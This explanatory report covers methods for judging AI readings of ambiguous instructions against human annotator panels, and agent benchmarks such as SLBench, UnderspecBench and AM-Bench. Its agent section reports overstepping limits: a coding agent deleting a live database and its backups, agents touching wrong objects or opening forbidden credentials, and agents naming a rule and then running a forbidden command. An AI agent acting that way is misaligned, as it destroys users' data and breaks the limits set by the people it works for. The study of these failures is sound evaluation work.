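The easiest rule is to require a minimum number of first choices, but it can't separate C from D, which have one each. Requiring two supporters removes most slips, but it also removes most rare readings. In a panel of twenty, a reading that 5% of people hold gets fewer than two votes 74% of the time, and a reading that 10% hold gets fewer than two 39% of the time.

#### Counting acceptances

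The acceptance share separates the two clearly, but it fails when most of the panel lack the knowledge to recognise a reading. Americans who have never heard "Cheesehead" used as a slur would probably reject that meaning, even though it is real. A one-line explanation would help, as long as every reading on the list gets one.

#### Asking the person who chose it

Of the five rules, only endorsement after explanation keeps C and drops D. It works well for removing slips but can't catch a lasting misunderstanding, so it isn't enough to justify adding a reading to the reference set.

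#### Looking for a group behind the reading

A reading that looks rare in the whole panel may be the normal one in some profession or region. Nine acceptances can reveal such a pattern, which a single first choice can't. Suppose eight of the twenty annotators manage customer databases, and seven of those eight accept C, compared with two of the other twelve. If the job made no difference, seven or more of the nine acceptances would come from database managers only about three times in a thousand. C would then be a good reading for an assistant sold to database managers, but a weak one for an assistant that everybody else uses.

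Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos built a test of this kind. It compares how polarized ratings are within a group, such as women or older people, with how polarized they are within random groups of the same size. If the members of a group agree with each other much more than random groups do, membership explains part of the split. In their data, gender and ethnicity often made a statistically significant difference. But the published formula gives a negative score to a group that agrees internally, while according to the accompanying text such a group should score above zero, so it is hard to know which of the listed groups agree more than random groups do.

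A developer should run the test on each instruction separately. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, pooling the two comments makes both groups look divided and hides the effect of gender. Similarly, database managers might favour merging for one instruction and oppose it for another.

This rule can't be a requirement, because some real readings aren't tied to any particular group. The seven people who chose B, for example, may have nothing in common. A group can also share a mistake, and a developer who checks twenty characteristics at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look important by chance.

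#### Comparing votes with predicted votes

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule for cases in which most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule selects the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 60% of people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. The people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many yes votes, because they know Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore between 60% and 90%, which is more than the 60% it actually gets. "No" gets more votes than predicted, so it wins. MIT News reported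 in 2017 that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

The rule seems well suited to minority readings, since it can favour a few people who noticed something the rest missed, but it gives bad results for the contact list. It drops C, which gets 5% of the first choices against a prediction of 8%. Many annotators find C reasonable and expect somebody to choose it, and that expectation counts against C. The rule keeps D, which gets 5% against a prediction of 1%, because hardly anyone expects a person to delete the whole address book, and a single slip is enough to exceed a prediction near zero. The rule also drops A, which gets 55% against a prediction of 62%, although nineteen of the twenty annotators accept it.

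Removing slips first and using a larger panel would fix the result for D, but the method would still assume that there is one correct answer. According to *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021), which sets out the mathematics for two possible answers, the method identifies which of two states the world is in if the number of people is large. An ambiguous instruction has no single correct reading, because A and B can both be acceptable. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reports that the approach still works when people approve several options, much as they do in a response set, but the aim is still to recover one correct ranking.

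People's tendency to overestimate how many others share their reading causes a further difficulty. Suppose an instruction has two readings, the majority's share is *s*, and everyone would guess the shares correctly except for adding 15 percentage points to their own side. That is roughly the average error that Waldon and colleagues found for disputable insurance cases. The average prediction for the majority reading is then

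*s* · (*s* + 0.15) + (1 − *s*) · (*s* − 0.15) = *s* + 0.15 · (2*s* − 1)

When the share of people who choose a reading, *s*, is more than one half, the predicted share is greater than *s*. With a 60–40 split, people predict 63% for the majority reading and 37% for the other, so the minority reading counts as surprisingly popular because its actual share of 40% is higher than predicted. The same would happen with any two readings, whatever their merits.

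The developer can still use the predictions to decide whom to question first. If the person who chose C also predicted that most people would choose A, that person had probably noticed the usual reading and preferred another. Somebody who chose D and expected nearly everyone to do the same is more likely to have misread the sentence or the options.

### What to do with a reading that stays in doubt

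These rules work better in sequence than as alternatives. Following up with the annotators who gave the rarest answers removes D with little effort. The share of the panel that accepts a reading then settles most of the remaining cases, and checking for groups can show that the panel has the wrong mix of people.

Even so, C remains in doubt. If its true acceptance share is 45%, the developer would need about 380 annotators to reduce the margin of error to five points and distinguish 45% from a threshold of 50%. Few teams will pay for that to settle one reading of one instruction. It makes more sense to mark C as disputed and report the assistant's score both with and without it.

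Research on *conformal prediction* shows what can go wrong if the developer keeps only the majority's choice. In this method, a system returns a set of possible labels, and the developer adjusts the size of the sets so that they contain the right label at a chosen rate. The system gives each label a score, usually its estimated probability. The developer checks the scores of the correct labels on some calibration examples and picks a cut-off that most of them reach. For a new example, the system returns every label whose score reaches the cut-off.

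The guarantee holds only for the kind of label used in calibration. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied the diagnosis of skin conditions from images, which dermatologists often disagree on. When they calibrated on the experts' majority label and aimed for a rate of 72%, the sets fell short of that rate by 10% on average when checked against the labels the experts actually gave.

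To see why, suppose that for every instruction 60% of users mean one thing and 40% mean another, and that the system estimates these probabilities perfectly. The majority label always scores 0.6, so the cut-off is 0.6 and the system returns only the majority reading. The returned sets always contain the majority label, but they contain the reading the user intended only 60% of the time.

Stutz and colleagues solve this by drawing several labels for each calibration example, in proportion to the experts' opinions. In the simple case, 40% of the labels drawn would then score 0.4. With a target of 95%, the cut-off would fall to 0.4 and the system would return both readings. The method closed the gap for skin conditions.

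The corrected guarantee covers what experts would say about the image, not what disease the patient has, because nobody had tested for that. The same limit applies to readings that come from a panel. The method also samples mistaken labels in proportion to how common they are, so if D were still in the data, one in twenty calibration labels for the contact list would mark deleting the address book as reasonable.

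## Comparing the system with one more annotator

Any two of the twenty people in the contact-list survey had the same first choice only 40% of the time. If an assistant also chooses the same reading as a typical annotator 40% of the time, it is behaving like one more annotator. Its disagreement matters only if it disagrees with people more often than they disagree with each other.

Researchers have built statistical tests on this idea, mainly to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. A developer can apply the same tests to an assistant's readings, but the tests favour the most common reading more than a check of acceptability should.

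### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a four-step test that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the system and the share who agree with the person set aside.
2. Let ρ_S be the proportion of items on which the system's share is at least as high as the person's, and ρ_P the proportion on which the person's share is at least as high as the system's. Ties count toward both.
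3. Test whether ρ_S is greater than ρ_P − ε, where ε is a margin in the system's favour. If it is significantly greater, the system wins against that person.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The system passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The correction is necessary because a system compared with many annotators will beat some of them by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false wins among all wins to 5%, even when the tests depend on one another. The tests are dependent here because each annotator helps to judge the others.

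The margin exists because a model is cheaper than a person, so a researcher may accept slightly worse labels. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers. The result depends heavily on this choice, since nearly every model in their data passed when the margin was above 0.3 and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. A developer who is checking an assistant isn't saving money on annotators, so a margin close to zero makes more sense.

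Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the time of GPT-4o on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. The exception was a task in which experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. Results also varied within tasks. Models rating photographs of skin lesions did well on colour but poorly on shape.

### The contact list, one person at a time

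We can apply the first two steps to the contact list, using the annotators' first choices and an assistant that does B (the lowest row). If the developer sets aside someone who chose A (the most recently updated row), ten of the other nineteen people agree with that person and seven agree with the assistant, so the assistant loses the comparison. If the developer sets aside someone who chose B, the assistant ties, because six of the others agree with both that person and the assistant.

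| Assistant's reading | Against the 11 who chose A | Against the 7 who chose B | Against the 1 who chose C | Against the 1 who chose D | Matches or beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ties | Wins | Wins | Wins | 20 of 20 |
| B | Loses | Ties | Wins | Wins | 9 of 20 |
| C | Loses | Loses | Ties | Wins | 2 of 20 |
| D | Loses | Loses | Wins | Ties | 2 of 20 |

The comparison uses only first choices, and C and D each have one, so they get the same result. The comparison therefore can't distinguish a minority reading that may be valid from a slip.

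B also does badly, even though seventeen of the twenty people accept it. Calderon and colleagues allow researchers to change how the test scores agreement. Scoring a reading by the share of the other annotators who accept it doesn't help, because slightly more people accept A, so B still matches or beats only nine people. A better score for this purpose is 1 if at least half of the others accept the reading and 0 if they don't. Coverage is based on the same idea. With this score, A and B both match or beat all twenty people, while C and D still match or beat only two.

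### Swapping one person for the system

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label many of the same items, but a crowdworker may label three items and leave. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that doesn't require a record of who gave which label.

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the system's label replaces one of the three labels on every item.
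3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The system passes if alpha falls by less than a margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

For panels of three, the margin is 0.1 · (1 − α), where α is the alpha among the human annotators alone, so the swap may increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.60, the mixed panels' alpha may fall as low as 0.56.

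To check the test, Omar and colleagues simulated annotators and models whose error rates they knew. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the annotators passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Some models can't handle some kinds of data, which left 201 model-dataset pairs. With the default prompt, an instruction to reason step by step, models passed in 71 pairs (35.3%). When each model used its best prompting method for the dataset, the number rose to 95 (47.3%). The 47.3% figure is a little inflated, because a model that tries four or five methods has extra chances to pass by luck. The best single method, a majority vote over three prompts, passed in 41.3% of pairs.

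Whether a model passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every model passed when predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and none passed when judging how persuasive an argument is or how severe hate speech is. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method.

One of the datasets, a set of small photographs, also has known correct answers. On this dataset, nine combinations of a model and a prompting method were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has one right answer, but it isn't evidence of how well it works on ambiguous instructions.

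Adding the model raised alpha in 49 of the 71 passing cases. Omar and colleagues suggest that a model that raises alpha may be better than another annotator from the same pool. For readings of an instruction, a rise in alpha mainly means that the system chooses the most common reading more consistently than people do.

### Which habits the tests reward

Both tests score a system over a whole collection of items, so neither shows whether a particular reading of an instruction is acceptable. To see which habits score well, suppose that a panel splits over each instruction in a large collection exactly as it does over the contact list, with different people making the rare choices each time.

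The table compares five imaginary assistants. The fourth column gives the average agreement within a panel of three people after the assistant replaces one of them. With all three people, the average agreement is 0.40.

| Assistant's habit | ρ_S | ρ_P | Agreement after the swap | Average share of people who accept its reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the reading like A | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 95% |
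| Always the reading like B | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 85% |
| Always the reading like C | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 45% |
| Always the reading like D | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Each reading as often as people choose it | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 84.5% |

An assistant that always takes the most common reading gets a perfect ρ_S. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that when the score is plain agreement, the best possible system always gives the majority label. The test keeps the annotators' answers separate, but a system still does best by matching the gold label.

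The two tests give different results for the assistant that always takes the reading like B. It fails the alternative annotator test, because 0.45 is far below 0.90, but it could pass AltRA-Test if the collection were large enough. Each instruction has its own readings, so chance agreement is close to zero and alpha is close to plain agreement. Disagreement then rises from 0.60 to 0.63, or about 6%, which is within the 10% that the margin allows. The results differ because the alternative annotator test counts how often the system is further from the group than a person is, while AltRA-Test measures how much further it is on average.

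The last assistant in the table is the most worrying. It behaves like a person picked at random from the panel, so it could pass both tests on a large enough collection. One time in twenty, it would do something like deleting the address book, but neither test counts this as a fault because people make such mistakes at the same rate.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that leaves more room for a second reading. In its benchmark of seven datasets, five professional annotators label every item, and a model's label counts as correct if it matches at least two of the five. If a developer picked five of the twenty contact-list annotators at random, A would pass about 90% of the time and B about 59%. C and D would never pass, because only one person chose each. The rule is more tolerant than a majority vote, but B's result still depends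 largely on which five people are picked.

### Groups, skewed data and other limits

A system can agree with a panel as a whole while disagreeing with some of the people in it. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a large group and a small group that held different views. Models that followed the large group usually passed, but models that followed the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated the panel, even if they made fewer errors than the human annotators.

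They therefore propose running the test separately within each group. They tried this on the safety ratings of the 350 DICES conversations, dividing the annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with the whole panel, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx annotators, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. All the failures were narrow, and a model is more likely to fail by chance at least once in 13 tests than with a single test. The results justify a closer look at the Latinx group's ratings, but they don't yet establish that the models misjudge what those annotators find unsafe.

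For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to items that a single annotator flags as offensive, or to annotators from minority groups. Both adjustments require the researcher to decide in advance whose disagreement deserves more weight. Omar and colleagues point out that choosing panels with more varied labels cannot replace knowing the annotators' groups, because the variety could come from a minority view or from mistakes.

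Skewed data can also hide a system's failures. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, 89% of the summaries had a majority score of 5 out of 5 for consistency with the source text. A model that gave every summary a 5 would pass, because it would tie with the annotators on nearly every item. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

A similar problem arises when most of the instructions are clear. Suppose everyone agrees about 90 of 100 instructions, and an assistant gets those right but loses every comparison on the other ten. Its ρ_S is 0.90 and each person's ρ_P is 1.00, so the assistant passes easily with a margin of 0.2. This is another reason to score the ambiguous instructions separately.

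In both tests, the standard a model must meet depends on the quality of the panel. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with careless annotators, and ask researchers to report inter-rater reliability alongside the result. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using AltRA-Test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and acknowledge that it can't detect errors the model shares with the annotators.

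### Agreement on texts that divide people

Models agree with people much less often on texts that people dispute. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, first released in September 2026, measured this with 14 yes-or-no labelling tasks from published political science. Three doctoral students and 13 models labelled the same 100 texts for each task. The researchers held out one student at a time, called a text clear if the other two agreed, and checked how often the models matched the held-out student.

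| Tasks | Agreement on clear texts | Agreement on texts that divided the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human reliability | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Seven with lower human reliability | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The models' agreement of 0.66 is lower than 0.89, but people do no better on the same texts. When two students disagree on a yes-or-no question, the held-out third student can agree with only one of them, so that student's agreement with the others is exactly 0.5. The held-out student is also always in the majority of the three on these texts, so 0.66 is roughly how often the models sided with two students against one.

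The real gap between undisputed and disputed texts is probably larger. The held-out student disagreed with the other two on some of the "clear" texts, and a model is likely to miss that student's label there. Removing those texts would probably raise the 0.89.

The pattern is similar after correcting for chance. In the seven more reliable tasks, the students' average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an average alpha with the students of 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same models' averages were 0.29 to 0.44. A developer who saw only the models' figures might blame the models for the whole drop in agreement.

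The standard was not especially high, because the students were the researchers themselves and had not practised the tasks together or discussed difficult cases. They chose not to so that people and models would have the same information, but they accept that a trained team would probably agree more. When they wrote a clearer codebook for one task, their own alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64, while two small older models got worse.

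Crowdworkers are an even weaker standard of comparison. The researchers also recruited 165 of them, and they consistently agreed with the students less than recent models did. An assistant that does as well as a crowdworker may therefore do worse than a careful reader.

### Comparing whole distributions

The tests so far use one answer from the system for each item. Researchers can also compare the spread of people's answers with the spread that the system predicts, or with the spread of its own answers over repeated runs.

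The Learning with Disagreements competitions were set up for this purpose. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), which describes the second competition, says that researchers still needed to think about how best to evaluate systems on tasks where people often disagree. The third, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), had one task of predicting how annotators' labels would be distributed for each item and another of predicting which label each annotator would give. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for datasets on sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference, the last of which used the first-round labels from VariErr.

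For labels with no natural order, the organisers scored predicted distributions by *Manhattan distance*. If *p*ₖ is the share of people who chose option *k* and *q*ₖ is the system's share, the distance is

Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

This is 0 for a perfect match and 2 when the distributions have nothing in common. For ratings on a scale, they used *Wasserstein distance*, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone rates a reply 6 for sarcasm, predicting 5 is a smaller error than predicting 1.

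Predictions of individual annotators can also be combined into a good prediction of the group. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models predict each annotator's label from examples of that person's earlier labels. The combined predictions gave distributions that were competitive with those of other teams. An assistant usually works for one user at a time, so predicting one person's reading may be the more useful skill.

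A developer who wants a model to estimate the spread of human labels should ask for that spread directly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. In one, the model stated what proportion of people would give a certain label. In the other, the researchers asked it ten times for the most likely human label and counted the answers. On items that divided people, the stated proportions were closer to the human ones in 98% of the comparisons. This is expected because a model that gives the most likely label should give the same one nearly every time.

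Ni and colleagues used two measures because each misses something. The first is the average gap between the predicted and actual proportions. The second is the correlation between predicted and actual variance, which measures how well the model predicts which items people will dispute. But a model that predicts 80% "yes" when only 20% of people say yes gets the variance exactly right even though it predicts the wrong majority answer.

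Models trained to reason through problems with a single checkable answer did worse on the divided items than comparable ordinary chat models. Their predicted proportions were better in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually helped. The models came from the DeepSeek-R1 generation, so the size of the effect may be different in newer ones. Still, a model that is better at mathematics may not be better at predicting where people disagree.

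### Why an assistant that acts once need not match the spread

Matching the human spread matters when the system stands in for a group of people. If a developer uses a model to estimate how many users would accept each reading, a model that always answers A is useless, even if A is a sensible reading. The spread also matters when the system has to decide whether to ask a clarifying question before acting. If an assistant predicts that users would split 55 to 35 between two readings, that is a reason to check which one this user means.

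An assistant that edits one contact list has a different job. If it does A every time, its Manhattan distance from the distribution of annotators' first choices is 0.90, even though 95% of annotators accept this. To reduce the distance to zero, in every twenty runs it would have to do B seven times and C and D once each. The average share of annotators who accept the result would then fall from 95% to 84.5%, and one user in twenty would lose most of an address book.

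Removing the slip would prevent the deletions but not the inconsistency. Someone who gives the same instruction every month probably wants the same rule each time, so an assistant that keeps the newest row in May and the lowest row in June will cause trouble even if both readings are acceptable.

Repeated runs are still worth doing because they let a developer count how often the assistant's reading falls outside the reference set. Ten runs are too few, because they have about a 60% chance of missing a reading that the assistant follows 5% of the time. As with annotators, it takes 59 for a 95% chance of finding it.

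## Instructions that an AI agent carries out

A system that misreads a question in AmbigQA or a sentence in AmbiEnt gives a wrong answer, which the user can still ignore. An AI *agent* carries out a task by itself with tools such as a command line, so when it misreads an instruction it may delete something. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent that was reportedly working on the company's test environment deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

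A developer who checks an agent therefore has to look at what it changed as well as how it understood the instruction, and judge whether it should have asked before acting.

### Comparing readings by their effects

Different readings can lead to the same action. Readings A (keep the most recently updated row) and B (keep the lowest row) select the same row when the newest row is also the lowest. The same reading can also have different effects. Two assistants that follow A might produce identical lists, but one might save the list as a new file while the other overwrites the only copy.

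To catch such differences, Ji and colleagues compare the state of the system before and after each run, including files, commands and connected services. They list the objects the agent should change and those it must leave alone. A run counts as a "safe success" only if the agent did the intended thing, touched no wrong objects, and used no command broader than it needed.

How an agent reaches a result can matter too. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that requires an agent to set the access permissions on a directory. An agent that sets them correctly but opens a forbidden source of credentials has finished the job but broken its rules. *AM-BENCH* scores *completion* and *compliance* separately, and counts a run as a success only if it passes on both.

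### SLBench: can a careful reader find the safe action?

*SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines *skills*, files of reusable instructions for agents. Under one skill, the agent must process clinical notes and then delete the uploaded files. An agent can produce a good summary and report success but leave the patient's notes on the disk. In 86 test cases built around linked rules of this kind, two coding agents running on six models acted unsafely between 35% and 70% of the time.

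The violations could have been the fault of the agents or the wording, so the researchers took 12 cases that had produced violations and gave each to three annotators. The annotators read the skill file and the user's request without seeing what the agent had done. They named the correct safe action and the clauses that supported it, rated the case's ambiguity from 1 to 5, and said whether they would need to ask a question before acting. They also judged whether a violation would more likely be the fault of the wording, the agent, or both.

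A case counted as ambiguous if its average rating was above 3.5 or if the annotators disagreed about the safe action. None of the 12 cases met either condition. The ratings averaged 2.0, and the highest average for any case was 3.0.

The audit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the annotators had also seen a statement of the safe and unsafe behaviour. They were checking an answer, which is easier than finding one. If a developer told the contact-list annotators that A was safe and D (delete everyone but the newest contact) was unsafe, and then asked for the correct action, they would all say A and might never mention B.

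The rating rule is also hard to trigger. Three ratings have to add up to at least 11 out of 15, so if two people see no ambiguity and give a 1, a 5 from the third raises the average to only 2.33. Seven of the 12 cases averaged exactly 2.33, which could come from three fairly mild ratings or from one person who found the case highly ambiguous. Chen and colleagues call the audit a sanity check, not a formal measure of agreement.

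In their second experiment, they rewrote the 12 skills to make the rules more prominent without changing the policy, and ran the same agent again. It violated the rules in five cases, down from 11 with the original wording, though the exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few cases. It seems that a text can be clear to a careful reader and still put an important rule where an agent will overlook it. A low ambiguity rating is a reason to call the agent's reading wrong, but the person who wrote the instruction may still be partly at fault.

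Chen and colleagues also found that agents' words and actions could conflict. Six of the 16 runs they examined for this contained evidence of both safe and unsafe behaviour. For example, an agent might mention the right requirement and then run a forbidden command. The study's grader labels such runs unsafe. If it had prioritised the safe evidence, the number of unsafe runs would have fallen from six to three.

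### Who decides what the instruction meant?

SLBench's annotators at least had the chance to disagree with the researchers. Most tests of agents under unclear instructions give nobody that chance.

UnderspecBench, a benchmark by Ji and colleagues, covers 69 tasks that involve running software systems, such as deleting old branches of a project. Each task starts with a fully explicit instruction, and the researchers substitute phrases in it to make 31 variants, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The variants differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they name the object, and how much damage a mistake would do. The correct action is the same for every version of a task. The researchers wrote it themselves, basing each task on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the behaviour of a real tool. They acknowledge that an agent may occasionally choose a defensible alternative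 and get no credit for it.

That limitation matters most for the vaguest instructions. When the prompt named the object exactly, agents that acted touched a wrong object in 9.6% of runs. With references such as "the old one", which fitted several objects, they did so in 75.1%. If three branches are old, each is a possible reading of "the old one", so in many of these runs the agent's error was choosing at all when the instruction didn't identify a single object, rather than misreading it.

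The headline result covers only the runs in which agents acted. They crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of those runs, depending on the agent and model, but in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs.

Higher stakes barely changed how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained, low-impact setting, and in 64.0% when it described a shared or live system where nobody could undo a mistake. This comparison doesn't depend on which object the researchers had in mind. The models were small or inexpensive and have since had successors, so the percentages may have changed.

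*Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about the status of its expected reading. It takes data-science tasks with a known answer and makes them ambiguous. One bike-sharing task originally told the agent to predict a column called "count". The ambiguous version renames that column "val_1", adds an invented column called "val_2" with the same spread of values, and tells the agent to predict "value".

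Human reviewers and language models checked that each edited task had at least two plausible interpretations and that the choice between them made a difference. The reviewers thus helped confirm the ambiguity, but the original task determined which answer counted as correct. Stoisser and colleagues call this a scoring convention and say that the original reading isn't the only correct one.

Five models built their predictions for the other column in 39% to 63% of these tasks. No reader could have done much better than chance, so these rates are a poor measure of how well the models interpret instructions. The real failure is that at most 4% of their final answers gave the user a chance to correct the choice. The models could not ask questions in this condition, but they could have stated their assumption.

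When the researchers let the agents ask one question before starting, GPT-5.4's share of wrong columns fell from 63% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 39% to 4%. Getting agents to ask at the right time was harder. Prompts that encouraged questions led agents to ask needless ones on clear tasks. When the prompt discouraged questions, GPT-5.4 never asked which measure of success to use on tasks that didn't specify one.

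AM-Bench has 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. A language model helped draft these versions, and the authors reviewed them. The benchmark scores every run against the complete version, including any rules the agent never saw. With full information, agents completed 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%. With the constraints missing, they completed 77.5% and succeeded in none.

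A score of zero shows how much the missing rules mattered, but it doesn't measure misreading, because no reading of a sentence can include a ban that nobody mentioned. A panel could still usefully judge which limits a sensible person would assume without being told. For example, most people would probably hesitate to open a password file just to schedule a meeting.

Asking for help also lowers an agent's raw score on AM-Bench, because nobody replies and the task stays unfinished. Huang and colleagues correct for this by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average on the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate then rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. A missing constraint is harder for an agent to notice than a missing goal.

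### SWE-bench Verified: when the tests allow one reading

Automatic tests can impose a single reading even when no one intended them to. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a widely used programming library. A user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they were missing something. A programmer could reasonably respond by making the function follow the setting or by announcing that the setting would be withdrawn. The test accepts only the second response and requires a warning in the exact words the library's developers settled on in a later discussion. The agent sees neither the discussion nor the test, so it would almost certainly fail even if it chose the expected reading.

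When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, it recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to help remove such tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the description was and on how far the tests rejected valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings on each question and dropped any task that got a 2 or 3 on either. The reviewers flagged the description in 38.3% of the tasks and the tests in 61.1%. Including tasks with other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3% of those reviewed.

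One objection was therefore enough to remove a task. If each reviewer had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging a sound task, the rule would discard 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted this loss to be more confident in the tasks that remained. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original collection to 33.2% on the 500 verified tasks. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase didn't come only from keeping easier tasks.

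OpenAI used the developers' judgments to decide which tasks to keep, not which readings to accept. It could instead have kept the scikit-learn report and written tests that either response would pass. That would have taken far more work, but it would have kept some ambiguous instructions in the collection.

OpenAI's later audit found that many flaws had still got through. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for something the description didn't mention. One task's description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests covered three. Agents often fixed the one described and then failed on the other two.

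Reviewers may miss these problems because they have to imagine a valid solution that the tests would reject, which is easier once somebody has written one. When OpenAI checked the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, it used models' attempts to find suspect tasks. It also gave its reviewing agents access to the surrounding code, since a description that looks unclear by itself often makes sense beside the code it refers to. Five engineers then examined each suspect task, and this human review found 249 of the 731 tasks to be broken. The developer of a contact-list assistant could borrow the method by showing the panel any unexpected result from a failed run, since it might reflect a reading that nobody had listed.

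OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release history. A pass therefore doesn't always mean that a model derived the expected reading from the instruction, because it may have already seen the answer.

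### An acceptable reading may still be unsafe to act on

Suppose the developer sets the acceptance threshold at 0.4, which puts C (merge the rows) in the reference set, and the assistant carries out C on the only copy of the contact list. Ana Ruiz now has one row, with the phone number from June and the city from January. Her other number is gone, and nothing shows that the remaining details came from different rows. If somebody had left the city blank in June because she had moved away from Porto, the merged row is wrong and the owner can't work out what happened. If the assistant had first asked whether to combine the two rows, both would still be there.

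Readings that nearly everyone accepts carry the same danger. Nineteen of the twenty annotators accept A, but A deletes 555-0148, which may be the number that works. Wide acceptance makes the owner less likely to object, but it doesn't reduce the loss.

Let *r* be the chance that the owner would reject the result, *h* the harm if so, and *k* the cost of asking. Acting without a question is the cheaper choice when

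*r* · *h* < *k*

As a rough guide, let *r* be the share of annotators who don't accept the reading, which is 0.05 for A and 0.55 for C. Suppose answering a question takes the owner one minute, restoring a backup takes two, and losing a contact for good is as bad as losing 100 minutes.

| Reading | Expected cost of acting with a backup | Expected cost of acting without one | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
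| A | 0.1 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| C | 1.1 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 minute |

The assistant should do A if there is a backup and ask if there isn't, even though A is an equally good reading of the words in both cases. The numbers are invented, and the annotators' answers are an imperfect guide to what this owner wants, but the advice would change with the stakes under any plausible numbers.

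Stoisser and colleagues' ideal agent asks whenever more than one interpretation is plausible. That suits their tasks, where every ambiguity affects the result and a wrong choice ruins the score. An assistant that followed this rule on a backed-up contact list would waste its owner's time. People who are asked too many questions can also stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. A request to "proceed with removing duplicates" might therefore protect little, while asking whether to keep 555-0101 or 555-0148 makes the owner look at the difference.

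OpenAI's guidance also depends on the consequences of an agent's actions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Under the spec, an assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate.

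The developer should therefore record one verdict on the reading and another on the decision to act without asking. For the original three-row list, the two verdicts might look like this:

| What the assistant does | Reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A and saves the result as a new file | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Follows A and overwrites the only copy | Acceptable | Should have asked or made a backup |
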